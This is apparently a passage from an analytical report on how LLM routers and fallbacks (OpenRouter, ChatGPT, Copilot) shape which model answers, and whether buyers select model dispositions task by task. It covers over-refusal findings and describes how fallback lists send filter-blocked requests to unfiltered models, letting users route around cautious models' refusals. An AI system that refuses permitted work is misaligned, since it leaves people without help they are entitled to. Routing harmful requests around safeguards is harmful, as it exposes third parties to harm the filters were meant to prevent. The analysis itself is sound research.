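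Even so, buyers' values could affect routing in this version. If many customers paid for a model partly because they liked its manner, its share of spending rose and the router sent it more requests within days. But the router favored whichever model received most of the money, so a buyer with unusual values got the model that big spenders liked. Spending also reflects inertia, so Ben, who had never looked at the rivals, and Chloe, who was locked in, each counted for as much as Ana, who had compared them all.

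By November the router had changed again. According to OpenRouter, a fast model now rates eleven aspects of each request, including the kind of task, how hard it is, whether speed matters, and whether a bigger model or more thinking would help. The router then weighs this rating against current prices, benchmark results and how much of the conversation a model already has in its cache. None of the factors OpenRouter names concerns how a model behaves. The router also decides how much a model should reason before it answers, and often changes that setting instead of changing the model.

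Changing models loses the cached text, so the router also has a small switching cost. In the worked example, if the conversation is already with X and moving it to Y would cost an extra $0.006, Y's score falls to $0.84 - 0.05 = 0.79$ and the conversation stays with X. The model that answers first therefore has an advantage until the task changes or the model starts to fail.

### The limits a buyer can set

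A buyer can list the models the router may use or exclude some, and a single entry can cover a developer's whole range or one dated version. She can also choose a low, medium or high cost tier, cap the price, and exclude hosts that store customers' data. A company can save these settings for everyone in an account and stop individual requests from overriding them. If no model meets these limits, the request fails with an error.

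Buyers can express a preference about dispositions only through these lists. A firm that wanted a cautious model could list three cautious ones, and the router would then choose among them on price and quality. OpenRouter suggests excluding models for legal compliance, to limit cost, or because they do a task badly, but buyers don't have to give a reason.

Some settings can also stop working without warning. OpenRouter runs separate versions of the router for general use, coding and testing, and each version reads only the request settings addressed to it. If a buyer excludes a model under the wrong version's name, the request still goes through and the router ignores the exclusion. The current router also ignores an old setting for keeping a conversation on one model, because it now handles this itself. Each response includes the name of the model that answered, and the buyer can request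 a record of the candidates and the reason for the choice, but the people who use her application normally see none of this.

### When a refusal counts as a failure

A fallback sends a request to another model when the first one fails, is unavailable or declines. If a host goes down, OpenRouter automatically tries another host for the same model. It switches to a different model only if the buyer has listed alternatives, because, OpenRouter says, only the buyer can decide which model should answer.

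According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, a request moves to the next model if the current one is down, has received too many requests, can't handle a text that long, or has a filter that blocks the request (a moderation flag). For blocked requests, OpenRouter's guide recommends an unfiltered model as the fallback. So a service can lose a request by being cautious, just as it can by being down.

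Suppose a firm lists model A first and model B as its fallback. A's filter blocks 100 of every 1,000 requests, and B answers 95 of those, so users get 5 refusals instead of 100. They would also get 5 if the firm had listed B first, because a refusal reaches the user only when both models decline. One permissive model anywhere on the list is therefore enough to prevent most of the refusals users would get from the other models.

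A buyer who adds a fallback model because she is tired of refusals has decided against caution. But OpenRouter recommends that every project set up fallbacks on its first day to protect against failures, and by default any error can trigger one. A firm that only wanted cover for outages has therefore also arranged for another model to answer whatever the first one blocks. In the same guide, OpenRouter suggests that customers who want fallbacks for only some errors consider Portkey, a rival service. Customers could also list only models about as cautious as their first choice.

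OpenRouter's fallback doesn't catch every refusal. If a model declines in an ordinary reply, OpenRouter has no error to detect, so it doesn't send the request to another model. A model that declines because of its training therefore keeps a request that it would have lost if a filter around it had refused. Most of the refusals that Weidener and colleagues collected from Anthropic's models seemed to come from the surrounding service, and such refusals are more likely to trigger a fallback.

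Anthropic has built its own fallback for requests that its safety filters decline, which can include harmless work on subjects such as cybersecurity or biology. According to spokes-wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), the customer gets a normal reply that carries a refusal marker and usually the subject concerned, and can then have another model try. Documentation for Inspect, a program for testing models from the UK AISI, a government institute that studies AI risks, gives the example of a request that passes from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. In that example, only a refusal by the filter triggers the fallback, not an outage. Anthropic keeps the sale, though the request no longer goes to the stricter model. The company probably expects the older model to be less dangerous on such subjects and so to need less filtering.

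Learned routers can hide refusals completely. In the example of models X and Y, suppose X declines 3% of such requests and gets 93% of the rest right. If the router's designers count a refusal as a wrong answer, X's quality is $0.97 \times 0.93$, or about 0.90, and Y wins as before. If they leave refusals out of the count, X's quality is 0.93, its score is 0.83, and X wins. So before any buyer sends a request, the designers' choice about how to count refusals has determined which model wins. For protein design, a router that counted refusals as errors would almost never use Kimi K2.6, which refused nearly everything. Laboratories that want designs would welcome this, but a university's safety office might not, and it would see no refusals to alert it to the change.

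Marking refusals as errors is often sensible, because most people who ask a harmless question want an answer. But marking justified refusals as errors too treats a model that is good at spotting dangerous requests as if it were merely unhelpful.

### Routing inside ChatGPT

With GPT-5, OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. The router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering. It considered the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools and whether the user had explicitly asked for more thought, and it learned from users' behaviour, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own document. Businesses that used the API bypassed the router and got direct access to the reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*.

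OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, on 11 December 2025, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. Free users' use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% in four months. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) adds that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because users preferred fast answers to better ones. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more. The change suited both users' apparent preference for speed and OpenAI's budget, so it doesn't show which OpenAI would have put first if they had conflicted.

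The router in that case chose between speed and depth, but a router can also choose between models with different dispositions. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models follow its safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

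By late September 2025 OpenAI was testing this. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to complaints from GPT-4o users in a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. He said that the system switched models one message at a time and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. The Decoder criticised the lack of notice to people who didn't ask, and called the replacement model more restrictive.

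Many subscribers had demanded GPT-4o back for its warmth a few weeks earlier. People probably care most about warmth when they write about something painful, and those were the messages OpenAI proposed to send to a different model. Subscribers who had chosen and paid for a warm model then didn't get it in those conversations.

OpenAI has a serious argument for routing dangerous conversations to another model. GPT-4o's people-pleasing could harm someone in a crisis, who may not be able to choose well which model will help her, and OpenAI is responsible for the result in a way that she isn't. But this doesn't justify routing all the "sensitive and emotional topics" Turley described, which include many ordinary conversations. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI shouldn't tell people each time it switches models.

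### Who sets the goal

OpenAI set the goal for ChatGPT's router because it owned the models, the router and the application. Elsewhere, several parties stand between the user and the model that answers, and each may leave the choice of model to the next.

Suppose a shop's customer likes short, frank answers. The shop bought its assistant from a software company, where an engineer on a budget set it to use the low-cost tier of OpenRouter's automatic router. OpenRouter decided how to weigh price against benchmark results. The customer's preference affects none of these decisions. If she gets a long-winded answer, she can complain to the shop, and the shop can complain to the software company. The engineer can then exclude the model that wrote the answer, if he can still identify it.

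The engineer had good reasons to delegate the choice, since no one can compare 400 models for every request, and prices and rankings change each week. But he gave up any say over matters that the router doesn't measure. He could regain some control by writing his own rules with software such as LiteLLM's. He could also add a term for values to the score, but he would need to measure each model's disposition with tests like Parikh's and decide how many cents a given disposition was worth.

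Microsoft shares the choice of model with its customers' administrators and employees. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and other Microsoft office programs, ran on OpenAI's models. In *Expanding model choice in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft announced that customers could also use Anthropic's Claude in Researcher, an agent that writes reports, and in Copilot Studio, where firms build their own agents. OpenAI's models remained the default. An employee could choose Claude for a report only after her company's administrator had switched it on. In January 2026 Microsoft switched Claude on by default for most business customers, but left it off by default in the European Union and Britain. Two employees with the same preferences could therefore get different models if their administrators kept the default settings for their regions.

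Microsoft's arrangement is closer to a menu than to a learned router, which helps someone who cares about a model's disposition. She can see that there are two models and learn how they differ. Copilot also makes Claude much easier to try, because her company already has a contract with Microsoft and stores her documents there. But she can choose only from the models that Microsoft offers and her administrator allows.

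### OpenRouter's sale and its claim to neutrality

On 19 August 2026 the payments company Stripe confirmed that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter. The companies disclosed no price, but Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, notes that the New York Times put it at $7.5 billion and Axios at more than $8 billion. Stripe completed the purchase on 10 November, according to Stripe Japan's *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026).

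When it announced the deal, OpenRouter said that it gives users every model on an equal footing, that it keeps this commitment regardless of the model, provider or parent company, and that "what's best for you, the user" would remain the only basis for its routing. It also said it wanted a market in which no model becomes the default "by inertia".

OpenRouter's owners and investors have interests in where it sends work. Stripe handles payments for AI developers and now also runs OpenRouter, which decides which of them get work. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* points out that this puts Stripe at both ends of the same sale. Before the purchase, OpenRouter's investors included a16z and the investment arm of Alphabet, which owns Google. No one has published evidence that any of them influenced the router.

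OpenRouter has a more direct interest because it keeps a flat share of what customers spend, so it earns more when a router picks a more expensive model. It charges no extra fee for routing. In the worked example, a fee of 5.5% would bring it 0.11 cents from X and 0.022 cents from Y. The router in that example picks Y anyway, and in practice OpenRouter's customers have moved towards cheaper models. Sacra's investment-research estimate, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, finds that this shift has cut OpenRouter's income per token by about 60%. The August router also cost less than the old one on most of OpenRouter's tests. But the current default costs more per task than the previous generation, which OpenRouter attributes to a wider range of models. Customers who want to keep their spending at the earlier level have to choose the low tier themselves.

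The flat fee supports the claim of neutrality between developers, since a dollar spent on Claude earns OpenRouter as much as a dollar spent on Gemini. But a router can treat every developer alike and still favour models with certain dispositions, because it favours whichever models do well on its chosen measures. Stripe understands these measures to be task complexity, price, speed and reliability. If a filter's refusals count against reliability, even a router that is fair to developers will steer work away from cautious services.

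### How much traffic routers decide

The only public figures for OpenRouter's automatic routers come from a June 2026 company post, relayed in traeai's *OpenRouter Pareto Router and Auto Router* (2026). The Auto Router was handling 12 billion tokens a day, and the Pareto Router, which lets programmers set the level of ability and the cost they want, almost 1 billion.

OpenRouter's weekly totals for March and late July come to about 3.9 and 8.3 trillion tokens a day, so the two routers together handled between 0.16% and 0.34% of the traffic. Nearly all requests still specified a model, even on a platform that exists to make models interchangeable.

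That share may have grown since, because OpenRouter redesigned the router in August and has promoted it. The figure also leaves out every router customers run themselves. If a firm uses LiteLLM's software to choose among models and then buys them through OpenRouter, each request names a model and looks like a deliberate choice. Sacra reports that routing is now a standard feature of many other products, including Cursor, the data platform Databricks and the expense manager Ramp, none of which appear in OpenRouter's count.

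ChatGPT's router probably affects many more people, but OpenAI hasn't published the share of messages the router moves from one model to another. There is no public figure for the whole market either.

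## Whether routing makes values a choice for each task

OpenRouter's automatic routers handled well under 1% of its traffic in mid-2026, but a buyer doesn't need one to use different models for different work. She can name one model in her coding tool and another in her chat application. If many buyers do this, models compete for each kind of task separately, and a disposition that suits one kind could spread there and nowhere else. The argument runs as follows:

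1. Buyers can send different requests to different models at little cost.
2. Tasks differ in the disposition that suits them.
3. Whoever picks the model can see the models' dispositions and give them weight.
4. So buyers select dispositions task by task, and several dispositions can survive side by side.

### Coding and roleplay

Suppose 70% of every buyer's requests are for coding and 30% are for roleplay, in which the model plays a character or helps to tell a story. Model X is worth 2 cents a request more than model Y in coding and 3 cents less in roleplay. A buyer who can use only one model compares the averages:

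$$0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 3 = 1.4 - 0.9 = 0.5 .$$

Suppose a buyer who must use one model for everything picks X. If every buyer does the same, Y disappears. If buyers can choose a model for each task, they use X for coding and Y for roleplay, so Y keeps the 30% of requests that are for roleplay.

Splitting the work gains her 0.9 cents a request over using X alone. Heavy users recover the cost of setting up the second model soonest, as they do when moving to a cheaper model. If setup costs $600, a firm with 100,000 requests a month recovers it in about three weeks, and a firm with 1,000 takes five and a half years.

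Y can also survive without anyone splitting their work. If 70% of buyers only code and the other 30% only roleplay, each buyer can use a single model and Y still keeps 30%. Splitting changes the outcome only for buyers whose work is mixed, and total usage doesn't show whether buyers specialize or split their work.

Y's survival also doesn't show that anyone cares about its disposition. If Y leads by 3 cents in roleplay because its price is 2.5 cents lower and roleplayers value its manner half a cent more than X's, it would keep the roleplay work even if its manner were no better. Disposition decides which model gets the work only if it changes the winner, as it would if X were a cent better on skill and price together but roleplayers valued Y's manner at 4 cents.

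Y's share of spending may also be much smaller than its share of use. *State of AI* reports that OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $1.96 per million tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $0.39 for a version of DeepSeek V3. If X and Y charged those prices and every request were the same length, Y would have 30% of the use and 8% of the spending. Its developer would get even less if other companies hosted the model.

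### Which models people use for which tasks

OpenRouter's customers use different developers' models for different work. In *State of AI*, a classifier labelled a random 0.25% of requests, with consistent labels from May 2025. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's Claude models. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models. Programming made up 40% to 60% of the use of Alibaba's Qwen models. Use of Google's models was spread over translation, science, technology and general knowledge.

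The labels are rough. The classifier read only the first 1,000 characters of each request, which in a long request may contain only the application's standing instructions. It also covered only customers who had agreed to have their requests classified in return for a discount, and people with embarrassing requests may have declined.

Demirer and colleagues measured how far a few models dominate each category on the same platform. They used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares in percent. One seller with the whole market scores 10,000, and two equal sellers score 5,000. Translation scored nearly 8,000, about what one model with 89% and another with 11% would give. Programming, health, marketing and many other categories scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and the platform as a whole scored well below most categories. The coding and roleplay example has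 the same pattern. With a choice for each task, each category scores 10,000 and the whole market scores $70^2 + 30^2 = 5{,}800$.

So models do lead in particular categories, but differences in skill and price could explain all of those leads. Demirer and colleagues averaged a public index of capability over the models that customers used in each category. Programming had the highest average, at 0.51, and translation the lowest, at 0.32. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. Buyers who want the cheapest model that can translate and the best model they can afford for code will choose different models for the two tasks, even if every model has the same character.

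Models also differ in what they are good at. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) tested 14 models on 294 questions, covering seven types of task in three languages. An ideal router, which always picked a model that got the answer right, would have beaten the best single model by 31 questions. Using the best model for each type of task recovered 19 of the 31. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the same answers were used to choose the best model for each type and to measure the gain. But it shows that people can have good reason to match models to tasks without caring about values.

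Some changes also seem too fast for disposition to explain. Science fell from more than half of OpenAI's use to under 15% during 2025. Parikh found that the manner of a developer's models mostly lasts from one version to the next, so it is a poor explanation for a customer base that changes within months. xAI's use was mostly programming until late November, when it broadened just as some consumer applications began to offer its model free.

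Roleplay is the best candidate for a category where a model's disposition affects which one users choose. Closed models' share of roleplay tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year, while the share of open models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%. *State of AI* suggests that roleplayers want lighter content filters. This is consistent with about 15% of roleplay tokens being labeled as adult content, which filters would catch first. Low price doesn't fully explain the change, because people who only wanted a cheap model could have used Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash, at about $0.15 per million tokens against $0.39 for DeepSeek V3. But they may have chosen DeepSeek because they thought it wrote better. Neither study measured how any model behaves, so neither can separate these explanations. Separating them would require two models of similar skill and price, one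 of which refuses more, and a record of which one roleplayers chose.

Other tasks also call for different dispositions. Someone writing a story may want a character who goes along with whatever she proposes, but an accountant doesn't want a model that goes along with his mistakes. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested financial agents for this by adding a user's contradictions, objections or personal profile to a task and checking whether the answers got worse. Objections to a correct answer caused only low to modest drops in performance. The fault is therefore real but, at least in that form, too small to make many firms change models.

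For some tasks the models on sale may hardly differ. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) created about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, such as voicing a feeling or keeping one's composure. They asked ten people which action they preferred, then asked 25 models for advice, requiring them to pick a side. Where people split evenly, a single model still gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average. When the researchers took one answer each from ten models of different families, more than eight in ten agreed. Someone who dislikes one assistant's advice will therefore probably get the same advice from the next.

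Taubenfeld and colleagues' result seems to conflict with *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, which found that twelve leading models ranked values differently by family. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* used more than 300,000 generated requests that force a model to put one value above another, a method designed to expose disagreement, while Taubenfeld and colleagues tested four emotional traits in ordinary advice. So choosing a model for each task gives buyers a real choice of character on some requests and very little on others, and personal advice may be one of the areas where it gives least.

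### Request, session, project

The first premise is that buyers can easily divide their work among models. This is true for single questions, because a user can send the next question to a different model. In WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with a chat assistant, 59% had only one turn.

In longer work, the discount for stored text can make switching to a cheaper model cost more than staying. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites prices for Claude Sonnet of $3.00 per million tokens of new input and $0.30 per million for stored input. Suppose a programmer has a session of 100,000 tokens with Sonnet, and another model charges $1.00 for new input and $0.10 for stored input. The next turn would cost 3 cents with Sonnet and 10 cents with the other model, which has not yet stored the session. Each later turn would cost 3 cents with Sonnet and 1 cent with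 the other model. Leaving out new text and replies, switching saves money only if at least five turns remain.

Xue and colleagues built a router that makes this calculation at every turn. It tracks how much of the conversation each model has stored, including models that last answered several turns ago. On recorded conversations with five models, it matched the strongest model's quality at up to 20% lower cost than the best rival router. So a router can still choose a model at every turn, but stored text makes the current model harder to displace as the session grows. Programming has the longest requests, which routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens according to *State of AI*.

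Handing a conversation to another model also changes the quality of the answers. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested every pairing of nine models, with one model conducting the conversation and the other answering the last turn. On questions about a passage, the largest effects were about 0.04 in either direction. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse when it took over from GPT-5 nano, and GPT-5 nano did better when it took over from Gemini 3. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), a proposal for future routers, cites swings of 4 to 13 percentage points. It suggests that a router should record which handovers go badly and stay with the first model in those cases. Routers built that way would in effect choose a model once per session.

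The unit of choice therefore depends on the work:

| Unit | What holds the model in place within it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | A single translation |
| Session | Stored text, earlier replies, hidden reasoning | An afternoon of debugging |
| Project | Prompts, tests and permissions | A customer-service assistant |
| Whole model | Approval, contract, habit | A firm with one permitted supplier |

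The more work each choice of model covers, the more the buyer has to accept a model's dispositions as a package. A programmer might spend 95% of a session writing code and 5% asking about security flaws, which a cautious model sometimes declines to discuss. If she has to choose one model for the session, she compares averages, as in the coding and roleplay example, and a small advantage in writing code will usually outweigh her wish for a bolder model on security. If she can choose for each question, she can use the bolder model for the security questions and the better coder for the rest.

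The evidence on how firms use models is thin and somewhat old. In the Azure records up to June 2025, most firms that used several models put over 90% of their use on one of them, which suggests that firms still usually chose one model for most of their work instead of choosing one for each task. But a firm with one product may have only one kind of task, so its records would look the same even if it chose carefully for each task. The finding that new Claude models take little use from Gemini could mean that buyers choose a model for each task and use the two for different tasks, or that Gemini's users are locked in.

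### Putting a disposition into figures

When a person chooses the model, the third premise is the easiest to satisfy. A roleplayer learns within minutes whether a model interrupts a story to lecture her, and she can use another model for stories and keep this one for code. Traits that show only on rare requests are as hard to notice here as when a new version changes them, so choosing a model for each task should select most strongly on traits that appear often in that task.

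Routing software can take a model's disposition into account only if it is written down. One way is for the buyer to write a rule, as LiteLLM's routes allow. *Arch-Router* (2025) recommends such rules over predicted quality scores where quality is a matter of taste. To write a rule that favours candour, the buyer must know which model is candid, but she doesn't have to put a price on candour.

A buyer could learn about models' values from published measurements, which are becoming more common. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scores models and human survey respondents on the same ten dimensions, taken from an established psychological theory of values. A router could use these ten scores as easily as it uses a price. However, the paper also finds that the values a model expresses depend partly on context, so scores from a survey-style test may not hold when the model is working from a company's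 long prompt. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) offers profiles meant for choosing between models, and reports that models are converging in basic reasoning while their tendency to flatter differs sharply between developers. If that continues, several models will do equally well on more requests, and routers will have to choose between them by price or disposition. Routers that have no measure of disposition will choose by price.

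A single measure of a model's behaviour can also mislead. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of agents in risky situations, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about equally often but differed in how safely they acted when they didn't refuse, for example in whether they asked for confirmation before carrying out a request. A router that ranked models by refusals would treat the two as interchangeable. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini took few risks whatever the circumstances. It notes that this could mean good judgment or a failure to notice danger, and proposes that tests report several aspects of a model's attitude to risk.

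A router could not rely on models' descriptions of themselves. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared what models claimed about themselves with the advice they gave, and the claims predicted the advice poorly. For example, models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended impulsive actions. A router would need measurements of behaviour, repeated for each new version, and someone would have to pay for them.

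Some researchers train routers directly on people's preferences, or on simulated ones. *PersonalizedRouter* (2025) used a language model to simulate 200 users, including a news editor who wants concise summaries and a student who wants detailed explanations. *LLMRouter* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.1 judge pairs of answers as various characters, such as a 71-year-old retired nurse from Italy, and trained a router on its judgments. These routers can learn preferences that nobody has written down. But the preferences in these two studies are a language model's guesses at what such people would like, and they concern length, tone and clarity much more than caution or honesty.

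### One model trained for every task

Even if all three premises held, buyers would be choosing among models that developers train for everyone. People who use Claude for coding and the few who use it for roleplay get the same model. So when a developer decides what the next version should be like, it combines the choices that buyers made task by task.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose coders would like a caution of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, people who want personal advice would like 0.8, and a developer gives each group weight according to its share of use. If $w_k$ is the share of task $k$ and $z_k$ is the caution its users want, the developer aims for

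$$z = \sum_k w_k z_k .$$

Developer A's users are 80% coders and 20% advice-seekers, so it aims for 0.32. Developer B's users are the reverse, so it aims for 0.68. The two models are closer together than the two groups' preferences, and neither group gets quite what it wants.

If advice-seekers can move easily, those using A will notice that B suits them better, and coders using B will notice that A suits them better. As they move, A's target falls towards 0.2 and B's rises towards 0.8. Free choice by task therefore undoes the pooling over a few versions, provided that the models are about equally good at both tasks. If A is much better at both, the advice-seekers stay with it, and B loses the customers who would have pulled its target away from A's.

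Coders would then set the tone for everyone. Programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to over half by late in the year, and every large developer now has reason to please programmers first. If coders made up 95% of A's tokens, A's target would be 0.23. Advice-seekers may still outnumber coders, since a coding agent uses far more tokens than someone asking for personal advice. A developer that counts users rather than tokens, as a consumer business might, would give advice-seekers more weight.

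The objection to this picture is that developers don't have to offer one character. They already sell different sizes and specialised versions, and ChatGPT has a menu of styles. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) goes further by training small add-ons to a single base model, arranged in pairs of opposite personas. A light classifier switches on the add-ons that seem to fit each request, and if none fits, the base model answers. With such a system, a developer could serve cautious and bold customers from one model, and the choice for each task would happen inside its own product. The developer would also decide which personas exist, so buyers could express only the preferences it had provided for.

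Training also probably doesn't average customers' wishes so neatly. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* found that cases where models disagreed most were 5 to 13 times as likely to involve breaches of the developer's own written rules. It traces many of these cases to contradictions and gaps in the rules. Some of a model's character thus seems to arise without anyone clearly deciding on it or any group of customers asking for it. No published study appears to test whether a developer's models drift towards the dispositions that suit its largest category of use. Such a study could use OpenRouter's existing data on task shares and measure dispositions with Parikh's method.

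### The model that objects least

A choice for each task might also undermine values that the same buyers endorse. Suppose a cautious model is worth 2 cents a request more than a permissive one on 98% of a buyer's work. It refuses the other 2%, where the permissive model is worth 10 cents more. A buyer who can use only one model takes the cautious one, because

$$0.98 \times 2 - 0.02 \times 10 = 1.76 .$$

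A buyer who must use one model for everything puts up with the cautious model's refusals for the sake of the rest of her work. If she can choose a model for each task, she keeps the cautious one for 98% of her work and sends the 2% it refuses to the permissive one. If other buyers do the same, the cautious model still has 98% of the market. Someone who saw only the shares would conclude that buyers overwhelmingly prefer it, even though its refusals no longer prevent any task from being done.

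A buyer may sincerely think that AI models should refuse dangerous requests, yet make an exception for each of her own because it seems harmless to her. If she uses one model for everything, its skill at coding gives her a reason to put up with its caution. With routing, she can keep using that model for code and send the requests it refuses to a less cautious one.

That is a loss only if the refusals were justified, and many are mistakes. *AURA-Eval* found that open models with extra safety training refused more often than other open models, even when there was a safe way to complete the task. If a model refuses a biologist's harmless protein design, sending it to another model does no harm. A model can also refuse less and still act well, for example by asking before it deletes a file. Choosing a model for each task lets buyers get around mistaken refusals, which they could not do if they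 used one model for everything.

Letting buyers choose a model for each task is most worrying where someone other than the buyer would suffer. A firm whose agent can move money has good reason to pick a model that stops to check, because the firm pays for the mistakes. It can use that model for payments and a quicker one for drafting emails, so choosing by task can favour cautious models. A person who wants help to harass a neighbour suffers none of the harm and will look for the model least likely to refuse. Some people fall between these cases because they would suffer the harm themselves, but later. For example, someone who wants reassurance about a bad investment may pick the assistant most likely to give it.

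Routers could take over some safety checks from models. *False Floors* (2026) cites the open-source vLLM Semantic Router, which checks each request for personal data and for attempts to get round safety rules before it selects a model. A company that installed such a check would apply one standard to all its models, and its staff could not avoid it by picking a less cautious one. However, the paper argues that tests of safety routing become unreliable when requests differ from those in the test. The check also protects only companies that choose to install it, and someone looking for the model that refuses least is unlikely to do so.
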